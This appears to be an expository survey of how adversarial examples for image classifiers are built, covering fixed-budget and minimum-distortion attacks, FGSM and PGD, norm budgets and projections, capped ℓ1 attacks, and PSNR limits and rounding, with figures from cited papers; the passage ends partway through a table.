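# Distortion limits and stopping rules in the making of adversarial examples

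## Adversarial examples and the two problems an attacker can solve

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. In the standard case, a network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker adds a faint pattern that a person would hardly notice, and the network gives a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs of unrelated things until AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

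Anyone who builds an adversarial example has to decide how large the change to the input may be and when to stop searching for a better one. Whether a larger limit makes the attack stronger depends on what "stronger" means, whether the attack uses the full limit, and how well it searches.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of n numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its output is a list of scores f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, one per class, called logits. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. A final operation, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which leaves their order unchanged. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the softmax gives about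 88%, 12% and under 1%.

Changing the pixels changes the logits, and the images whose two highest logits are equal form the decision boundary, which here separates images classified as "cat" from those classified as "dog". To cause an error, an attacker has to move x across this boundary, which for this image means closing a gap of 2 between the logits. The change added to the image is called the perturbation, δ, and the changed image is x + δ.

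The gradient gives the attacker a direction to move in. It is a list of n numbers, one per pixel value, each measuring how fast a score rises as that value rises. In the space of images, it points in the direction that raises the score fastest over a short move of a given length, and the opposite direction lowers the score fastest. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all n numbers at once. Attackers usually take the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The most common loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so raising it lowers that probability. The gradient describes slopes only very close to x. Slopes further away may differ, and many attacks differ mainly in how they handle this.

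### Two optimisation problems

An attacker wants the model to make a confident error and the perturbation to be small, but these aims conflict. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write the task as one optimisation problem with both aims, then divide existing attacks into two families by which aim they treat as a constraint.

A fixed-budget attack makes the error as large as it can within a limit ε, the budget. With t for the true class and L for the loss, the problem is:

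> maximise L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation according to some norm, for instance the largest change to any single pixel value, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The perturbation can be any size up to the budget, with no benefit to making it smaller. Because the loss can keep rising after the label has flipped, an attack of this kind continues to change the image after it crosses the decision boundary.

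A minimum-distortion attack has no budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

> minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The size of the exact solution is the minimum distance of x. The minimum-distortion problem doesn't reward confidence in the wrong class, so the solution lies just across the decision boundary. For the picture of the cat, a fixed-budget attack with a large ε might end with logits of 9 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", while a minimum-distortion attack would end with 4.01 and 4.00.

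The requirement that the label change is hard for gradient methods to handle, because labels change abruptly while scores change smoothly. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) refined the idea in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They minimised ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ), where g stays positive until the network predicts the desired wrong class. The attack rarely succeeds when the weight c is small, and when c is large it always succeeds but returns needlessly large perturbations, so they used binary search to find a suitable value. They also compared seven choices of g. The best used the difference between logits, and the worst, the cross-entropy favoured in earlier work, gave perturbations three times as large.

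According to *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019), a fixed-budget attack yields a probability of success for each ε, while a minimum-distortion attack yields an expected distortion, which is informative when success is close to certain. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends reporting distortion rather than a success rate for attacks without a bound, because an attacker free to replace the whole image can always produce an error.

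The usual measures for a fixed budget ε are the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified) and robust accuracy (the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack). Minimum distances contain the same information for every budget, since a perfect attack with budget ε succeeds on exactly those images whose minimum distance is at most ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this to draw the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε from a single set of minimum-distortion runs. An attacker can also estimate minimum distances by running a fixed-budget attack at many values of ε and keeping the smallest that works. Zhang and colleagues found this effective but computationally demanding.

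No practical attack is perfect, and the errors always make the classifier look more robust than it is. The distance an attack returns is never less than the true minimum distance, and the robust accuracy it measures is never less than the true robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given input, but according to *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, these bounds are often far too pessimistic.

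### One gradient step, and many

The simplest fixed-budget attack takes a single step. Over a short move the loss is nearly linear, so L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient at x and g·δ is the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient entry times the change. If no value may change by more than ε, that sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that its own gradient entry indicates:

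> δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived this rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network, backpropagates once, keeps only the sign of each gradient value, and adds or subtracts ε accordingly. Current implementations, such as the one in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), then clip any value outside the valid range.

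The derivation also explains how changes too small to see can have a large effect. If a score is linear in n pixel values and its weights have average magnitude m, the step shifts the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, while no single value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, shifts the score about as much as moving 590 values with weights of average magnitude across their full range.

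FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a non-linear maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Deep networks are only piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM example crosses more linear regions than a path in a random direction does, which contradicts the assumption that the image and its FGSM example lie in the same region. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit is mostly linear along the path from an image to an adversarial example (a correlation above 0.9). The two findings are compatible because the logit's slope can change slightly many times while the logit stays roughly linear overall, though even small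 changes in slope can make a single long step miss.

FGSM also changes every pixel value by the full budget ε, unless clipping reduces the change or the gradient entry is zero. It does this even if a tenth of ε would have been enough to change the classification. Carlini and Wagner describe the method as designed to be fast rather than optimal.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the long step with many short ones and computed a fresh gradient at each:

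> x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

Here gₖ is the gradient at xₖ, α is the step size, and the clipping keeps every value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. This clipping is a projection, meaning that it moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. The method is called iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) or the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale at each step and took 10 steps for a budget of 8, enough to reach the edge of the allowed set. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the iterated version was more damaging than the single-step version for budgets below 48.

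The standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), established by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), uses the same update but starts at a random point in the allowed set. The attacker can then restart from other points and keep the best result. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts each. The end points were far apart but had similar losses, which suggested that another start would seldom find a much higher loss.

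The same paper shows how much the search matters at a fixed budget. Its network was trained on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The results of FGSM and 20 steps of PGD differ by ten percentage points with the same distortion limit. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, usually finds errors that PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one classifier had a robust accuracy of 48.4% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255.

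A success rate should state which inputs it covers. Cinà and colleagues count over the whole test set, so an image the classifier already got wrong counts as a success with no perturbation. By that count, 20-step PGD succeeds on 54.2% of the CIFAR-10 images. Among the images the classifier originally got right, the rate is about 47.5%, assuming the attack corrects none of the existing errors.

### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

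All of these methods need gradients, so they assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the classifier's parameters. In a hard-label attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the example on one model, the source, and uses it against another, the target.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so its gradient steps raise the loss for the true class. A targeted attack must produce a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, so its steps lower the loss for that class. Kurakin and colleagues added a targeted version because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

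### Four meanings of "stronger"

Researchers call one attack stronger than another for at least four reasons. The most common is that it fools more inputs at the same budget, as PGD does compared with FGSM in the table above.

An attack may instead produce more confident errors. A convenient measure is the confidence margin, which is the logit of the wrong class minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is negative before the attack succeeds and positive afterwards. In the cat example, each attack fooled the classifier once, but the generous fixed-budget attack had a margin of 8 and the minimum-distortion attack had a margin of 0.01. Carlini and Wagner's attack includes a setting that lets the attacker require a larger margin than an error needs.

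The two kinds of attack rank differently when judged by how well their examples transfer to another model. Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) explain in *HORNET* that minimum-distortion examples sit close to the source model's boundary and often fail on a target model whose boundary is slightly different, while fixed-budget examples transfer better but are easier to see. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, accordingly tests transfer at five budgets, from 2/255, which is nearly invisible, to 32/255, which is plainly visible.

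Finally, an attack can be stronger because it needs less distortion for the same error. Mądry and colleagues combine this with confidence, describing strong adversarial examples as ones that fool a model with high confidence and only a small perturbation. Since higher confidence generally requires more distortion, an attack can improve on one of these criteria and get worse on the other.

An experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows that adversarial examples can improve by one measure while getting worse by another. They split the training images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, into halves, trained small networks on each, and made near-minimal adversarial examples for one network. The examples fooled that network every time. They fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network of the original shape trained on the other half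 5.9% of the time. The researchers then enlarged the same perturbations, without changing their direction, from a typical pixel change of about 0.06 to 0.1. The two transfer rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size caused an error rate under 3%. The success rate on the source network was already 100% and could not improve, and the larger perturbations were worse when judged by distortion.

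## Limits on the size of a change, measured by norms

A budget ε has no meaning until the attacker also chooses a norm, the rule that turns the n changes in δ into a single size. Research on adversarial examples mostly uses four:

> ‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries of δ that are not zero
>
> ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
>
> ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
>
> ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

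Suppose an image has only four pixel values and the perturbation is δ = (0.12, −0.04, 0.03, 0). Its ℓ0 size is 3, its ℓ1 size is 0.19, its ℓ2 size is 0.13 and its ℓ∞ size is 0.12. The ℓ0 count is called a norm only by convention, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm, but doubling δ leaves the count at 3.

Rearranging the entries of δ leaves all four norms unchanged, so a perturbation has the same size whether it falls on a face or on the sky behind it.

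### The perturbations that each limit favours

For an image consisting of two values, the perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget fill a square, and those within an ℓ2 budget fill a disc. Those within an ℓ1 budget fill a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where only one value changes. An ℓ0 budget of 1 allows only perturbations on the axes. It doesn't limit how far the changed value can move, so the only limit is the valid pixel range.

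These shapes determine which perturbations an attack tends to produce. Where the loss is nearly linear, the best perturbation is the allowed point that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient. On a square or a cube that point is normally a corner, where every value changes by the full ε. On the diamond it is also a corner, but there the whole budget goes into one value. A disc has no corners, and the best point changes each value in proportion to its gradient entry. With a gradient of (6, −3, 2, 0) and a budget of 0.1 in each norm, the results are:

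| Norm | Best perturbation | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029, 0) | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 |

The first row is FGSM. The rises cannot be used to rank the norms by strength, because a budget of 0.1 allows much larger changes in ℓ∞ than in ℓ1.

The ℓ1 rule fails at realistic budgets, because a common ℓ1 budget is 12 and no pixel value can change by more than 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step when pixel values must also stay within their valid range. The attacker sorts the values by the size of their gradient entries, largest first, and moves each in turn to the end of its range until the budget runs out. In a random image, a value has room to move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 allows about 24 such moves. The exact expectation for images of about CIFAR-10's size is 24.7.

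Changing 25 of 3,072 values at each step makes slow progress, so Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts with steps that change a fifth of all values and changes fewer as the search goes on. By the end, the steps changed roughly 2ε values on average, close to the theoretical figure, although the algorithm did not require this.

The valid range also links ℓ1 to ℓ0. If k values change, each by at most 1, the changes add up to at most k, so an ℓ1 budget of k allows every change that an ℓ0 budget of k allows. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) relied on this in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* when they used ℓ0 attacks to test robustness in ℓ1.

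### How projection enforces a limit

The nearest allowed point, to which projection moves the image, is the nearest in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the budget. The operation differs from norm to norm. For the perturbation (0.12, −0.04, 0.03, 0) and a budget of 0.1:

- In ℓ∞, the attacker clips each entry to the interval from −ε to ε, which gives (0.1, −0.04, 0.03, 0).
- In ℓ2, the attacker multiplies all entries by ε/‖δ‖₂, here 0.77, which gives (0.092, −0.031, 0.023, 0).
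- In ℓ1, the attacker subtracts the same amount λ from the magnitude of every entry, stopping at zero, and chooses λ so that the remainder adds up to ε. Here λ = 0.03 and the result is (0.09, −0.01, 0, 0).

For an ℓ0 budget of k, the attacker keeps the k largest entries of the perturbation and sets the others to zero. The ℓ1 projection also sets entries to zero, so it tends to make perturbations sparse even when the gradient steps are not.

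The adversarial example must also be a valid image. In ℓ∞, the clip in I-FGSM ensures this by keeping each pixel value between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε). In ℓ1, the order of projection and clipping matters. Earlier attacks projected onto the ℓ1 ball first and then clipped to the valid range, which respects both limits but can leave much of the allowed change unused.

Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.4, and a step would raise the pixels by 0.5 and 0.3. The ℓ1 projection subtracts 0.2 from each change, leaving 0.3 and 0.1. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.1, which use half the budget. The allowed perturbation nearest to the original step is 0.1 and 0.3, which uses the full budget.

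Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage method never ends further from the original image, in ℓ1, than the exact projection does, and that under mild conditions it ends strictly closer. The attack then cannot reach part of the allowed set. The exact projection performs the subtraction and the clipping together, choosing λ so that the total after clipping meets the budget, and takes about as long to compute. In a simulation with steps that changed fewer than 50 values, the two-stage method ended well inside the ℓ1 ball, while the exact projection stayed at its edge. SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 attack, has this problem because it changes about 31 values per step on CIFAR-10.

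Maini and colleagues reported that one of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 53.0% of images correctly under ℓ1 attacks with ε = 12. ℓ1-APGD, run with two different losses, lowered that accuracy to 46.5%. The projection accounts for only part of the difference, since ℓ1-APGD also adapts its step size and sparsity.

### Converting one norm into another

If a perturbation changes k values, its sizes in the different norms obey a chain of inequalities:

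> ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ k · ‖δ‖∞

For the four-value example, the chain is 0.12 ≤ 0.13 ≤ 0.19 ≤ 0.23 ≤ 0.36. The first two inequalities become equalities when only one value changes, and the last two when all k changes have the same magnitude. Since k can be as large as n, the conversions are loose for real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 can have any ℓ2 size from 0.03 to 1.74 and any ℓ1 size from 0.03 to 96.

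A further inequality, ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞, bounds the ℓ2 size of a change when an attack must respect both an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ limit. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ1 limit of 4 alone permits an ℓ2 size of up to 2. If no value may change by more than 16/255, that maximum falls to about 0.5.

### The customary budgets

Most evaluations use the same few budgets. Scionis and colleagues list them as the reference values for AutoAttack:

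| Dataset | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

These numbers are conventions. *RobustBench* took its thresholds from earlier papers, on the understanding that no perturbation within the budget should change an image's true label. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture which images look alike to people. They treated the ℓ∞ ball as a natural choice and left fuller definitions of similarity to later research. The ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 has a shorter history. Maini and colleagues used 12, along with 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.03 in ℓ∞, and Croce and Hein followed them.

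The three budgets in a row of the table allow different sets of changes, and none of these sets contains another. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ∞ budget, produces a change more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget and eight times the ℓ1 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. A defence that works in one norm may therefore fail in another.

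Maini and colleagues measured how poorly networks trained against attacks in one norm resist attacks in another. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 50.7% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks and 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks. A network trained against ℓ2 attacks classified 61.6% correctly under ℓ2 attacks and 28.3% under ℓ∞ attacks. They then trained a network on attacks that, at each step, tried all three norms and kept whichever raised the loss most. It classified 47.0% correctly against an attacker free to use any of the three. Most evaluations do not test for such failures, since, according to Scionis and colleagues, the available benchmarks do not cover sparse perturbations.

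### An ℓ1 budget with a cap on each value

An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker turn 12 values of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white. It also lets the attacker change 3,060 of the 3,072 values by 1/255 each. The norm treats the two perturbations as equally large. Existing ℓ1 attacks tend to produce concentrated perturbations, and Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks depend on that concentration. They kept the ℓ1 budget and added a cap c on the change to any single value:

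> ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

With c = 1 this is the ordinary ℓ1 problem, since the valid range already rules out larger changes. Lowering c removes perturbations from the allowed set and adds none. If a step proposes the perturbation v, the nearest allowed perturbation has entries

> δᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), clipped to lie between max(−c, −xᵢ) and min(c, 1 − xᵢ)

If clipping alone brings the total within ε, λ is zero. Otherwise, the attacker increases λ until the total equals ε. The total never rises as λ increases, so the attacker can find the right value by bisection.

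Shirian and colleagues added this projection to three attacks without changing their objectives or step rules. ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE are fixed-budget attacks, and FMN is a minimum-distortion attack. The researchers tested each attack on six classifiers with ordinary training, which gave 18 settings. Two classifiers were for CIFAR-10, two for ImageNet and two for CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The main budgets were 4 for the CIFAR sets, a third of the customary budget, and 20 for ImageNet, half the customary budget. Success rates cover only images that the classifier originally got right. For each setting, the researchers tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and selected the tightest one that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

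The selected cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 settings, with a median of 8/255. At the selected caps, the median setting kept 97% of the attack's success while the largest single change fell by 80%. A cap of 4/255 reduced the success of ℓ1-APGD against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 89.0% to 85.0%.

The selection rule guarantees that the first of those medians is at least 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative. That tightness depends somewhat on the rule, since requiring 99% of the original success moves the median cap to 32/255. It doesn't seem to depend on a weak search. With five restarts instead of one on a CIFAR-10 network, ℓ1-APGD still kept 95.8% of its uncapped success at the same cap. Doubling the ℓ1 budget tightened the selected cap in ten settings, left it unchanged in eight and loosened it in none.

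The capped and uncapped SLIDE runs are not fully comparable, because the uncapped runs used the attack's original projection and the capped runs used the exact one. In a few settings, success even rose under a cap. The capped set lies inside the uncapped one, so this can only reflect an imperfect search.

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation from ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE, measured its ℓ1 size, and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. They compared the two perturbations in each pair by largest change and by effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂². Effective support equals k when k values change by the same amount, and it is lower when a few changes are much larger than the rest. In the four-value example, three values change but the effective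 support is 2.1.

| Dataset and attack | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1-APGD | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.285 | 0.126 | 38 | 55 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.154 | 0.031 | 502 | 981 |

The entries are medians, and the two perturbations in each pair have nearly identical ℓ1 sizes. The uncapped attack also succeeded on 97% to nearly 100% of these images, so very different perturbations of nearly equal ℓ1 size fooled the same classifier on the same images. On ImageNet, the capped perturbations also had lower scores on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

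The cap forces some of the spreading. If no coordinate can change by more than c, the effective support of a perturbation δ must be at least ‖δ‖₁/c, which is 1,275 for an ℓ1 size of 20 and a cap of 4/255. In the experiment, the attack usually succeeded despite this constraint.

Adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from attacked images, gave less regular results. Shirian and colleagues tested four with ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE:

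- The ℓ1-trained network from *Mind the Box* resembled the ordinary models most. ℓ1-APGD kept 97% of its success at a cap of 32/255, although that success was only 8.7% to begin with.
- The network of Maini and colleagues, trained against three norms at once, needed a cap of 64/255 for both attacks.
- Against two ℓ∞-trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success at every cap tested.

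The failure against ℓ∞-trained networks is plausible because their training makes them resist small changes to every pixel, so large changes to a few pixels are more likely to fool them. SLIDE kept all its success against the ImageNet network at a cap of 4/255, which seems to contradict this, but it had fooled that network on only 44 of 731 images (6.0%). With so few successes, two or three images can determine whether a cap meets the 95% rule.

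### Enforcing a limit during the search or afterwards

An easier way to impose the cap is to run an ordinary ℓ1 attack and clip the finished perturbation. Shirian and colleagues compared the two procedures on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, with an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255.

| Attack | Success with clipping afterwards | Success with the cap enforced at every step |
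|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

Clipping a perturbation after the attack finishes and enforcing the cap at every step both return perturbations that satisfy the same limits. Clipping afterwards cuts down the largest changes, which contributed most to the attack, and the attack cannot then compensate by changing other pixels. An attack that enforces the cap at every step computes new gradients from an image that already meets it, and can shift the changes to other pixels.

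Clipping lowers the success rate by 45 percentage points for ℓ1-APGD and 88 for FMN. This is consistent with FMN's search for minimum-distortion examples, since removing almost any of the perturbation is likely to bring them back across the decision boundary. Many of ℓ1-APGD's fixed-budget examples lie farther past the boundary and can lose some of the perturbation without crossing back. A low success rate after clipping is therefore weak evidence about whether adversarial perturbations exist within the cap.

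The same issue arises with the valid pixel range. DeepFool, an early minimum-distortion attack, approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on it, and then clips the result to valid pixel values, which can move the image off the surface. The FAB attack, introduced in Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020), instead computes the nearest point on the surface that is also a valid image. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and several ℓ2 budgets, average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. FAB also pulls each step back towards the original image and continues after its first success, so the gap does not measure the effect of the projection alone.

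A search can temporarily exceed the limit as long as it ends within it. The strongest version of ℓ1-APGD uses a limit of 3ε for the first 30% of its steps, 2ε for the next 30%, and ε for the last 40%, projecting the image onto the smaller set each time the limit shrinks. In Croce and Hein's tests on two CIFAR-10 models, this found higher losses than searching within ε from the start. Each projection cuts back an oversized perturbation, as clipping a finished one does, but the attack still has at least 40% of its steps left to raise the loss again.

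## Limits on image quality, measured by PSNR

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is stricter for a large image than for a small one, because the same total change is spread over more pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality in compression and video work, corrects for image size. It is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less distortion. Some attackers set a minimum PSNR instead of a norm budget, and some also use PSNR to decide when to stop.

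### From squared error to decibels

The calculation starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes:

> MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n = ‖δ‖₂² / n

PSNR is the square of the pixel range divided by the MSE, on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1 the range is 1, so:

> PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE) = 20 log₁₀(√n / ‖δ‖₂)

The perturbation (0.12, −0.04, 0.03, 0) from the previous section has an ℓ2 size of 0.13, which gives an MSE of 0.0042 and a PSNR of 23.7 dB. Doubling a perturbation lowers the PSNR by 6 dB, and multiplying it by ten lowers the PSNR by 20 dB.

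The original image x does not appear in the formula. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, use this to turn a PSNR floor into a norm budget. If the PSNR must be at least P, then

> ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · 10^(−P/20)

A PSNR floor is therefore an ℓ2 budget that grows with the square root of the number of values in the image, and an attacker can enforce it with the ordinary ℓ2 projection. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same floor allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm seven times as large. The usual ℓ2 budgets, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, differ by a factor of six, so they correspond to similar PSNRs.

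An ℓ∞ budget also guarantees a minimum PSNR. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the MSE is at most ε² and the PSNR is at least −20 log₁₀ ε, whatever the size of the image.

| Budget | Image | Guaranteed PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 4/255 | any size | 36.1 dB |
| ℓ∞ of 8/255 | any size | 30.1 dB |
| ℓ∞ of 16/255 | any size | 24.0 dB |
| ℓ2 of 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 40.9 dB |
| ℓ2 of 3.0 | 224 × 224 in colour, 150,528 values | 42.2 dB |

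An attack reaches the minimum PSNR for an ℓ∞ budget only if it changes every pixel value by the full ε, as FGSM nearly does. Iterative attacks often stay well above that minimum. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used white-box PGD with a budget of 8/255 to attack a method that identifies which AI model generated an image. The resulting images had a PSNR of 39.2 dB, 9 dB above the guaranteed minimum. That corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 2.8 grey levels (steps on the 0-to-255 scale) out of the 8 allowed.

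The range in the formula has to match the pixel values. It is 255 for values from 0 to 255, and 2 for networks whose inputs run from −1 to 1. Using a range of 1 for the latter gives a PSNR 6 dB too low.

### A floor on every image or an average over successes

A 40 dB floor applies to every image that an attack returns, while a 40 dB average allows some much worse images, such as a 30 dB image offset by a 50 dB one. Averaging the MSE of those two images before converting to PSNR gives 33 dB, because the worse image contributes almost all of the error. Wang and colleagues use this stricter calculation.

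Many papers average PSNR only over successful attacks. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) did so in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, when they attacked networks that detect resized or filtered photographs. They chose attack strengths that kept the average PSNR above 40 dB. Nearly every attack succeeded on the source network, so leaving out the failures made little difference to the average there.

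When many attacks fail, leaving them out of the average can reverse a comparison, because the failures tend to be the images that need the most distortion. Zhang and colleagues tested DDN, a minimum-distortion attack, on an adversarially trained MNIST network. With 20 steps, DDN fooled the network on 43% of the correctly classified images, and the successful perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 1.61. With 100 steps, it fooled the network on all of them, with an average of 2.12. These averages correspond to 24.8 dB and 22.4 dB, so the shorter search appears to give better quality even though it failed on most images. Within an ℓ2 budget of 2, however, the longer search succeeded on 48% of the images and the shorter one on 32%.

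*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) reports the median PSNR of successful attacks only. The attacks were run on 50 images that a detector of AI-generated pictures had classified correctly. With a budget of 2/255, they succeeded on 45 images, with a median PSNR of 43.8 dB. With a budget of 8/255, they succeeded on all 50, so a median over successes at that budget would include the five hardest images, which the median at 2/255 leaves out.

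### Saving the image as whole numbers

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most attacks compute with real numbers, so saving an adversarial example rounds each value to the nearest grey level. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level, their mean square is Δ²/12, where Δ = 1/255 is one grey level. Rounding alone then gives a PSNR of 58.9 dB.

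Zhang and colleagues show that rounding raises the expected squared distortion from ‖δ‖₂² to about ‖δ‖₂² + nΔ²/12. For colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, the added term alone corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of 0.59. This is negligible next to a perturbation of norm 5, but many minimum-distortion attacks return perturbations smaller than 0.59.

The formula fails for very small perturbations because the original image consists of whole numbers, so rounding removes any change of less than half a grey level. If a perturbation changes every value by the same amount and has a PSNR above 54.2 dB, rounding removes it completely. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at this image size, rounding almost always removes a random update with an ℓ2 size below 0.1, which wastes a step of the attack.

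At a PSNR of 70 dB, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 0.08 of a grey level, and saving the image as whole numbers rounds this change away. A whole-number image can have a PSNR of 70 dB only if one value in 154 differs from the original by one grey level and the rest are unchanged. An attack that reports a PSNR near 70 dB for unrounded images may therefore fail once someone saves them.

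The boundary-projection attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced operates in this range. It first crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it to reduce the distortion. On ImageNet, its unrounded perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 0.16, equivalent to about 70 dB. The researchers compared it with three other attacks at 100 gradient computations per image:

| Attack on ImageNet | Average ℓ2 size, unrounded | Average ℓ2 size, rounded | Success within ℓ2 of 1, unrounded | Success within ℓ2 of 1, rounded |
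|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with an ℓ2 budget | 1.11 | 1.85 | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.37 | 1.70 | 23% | 0% |
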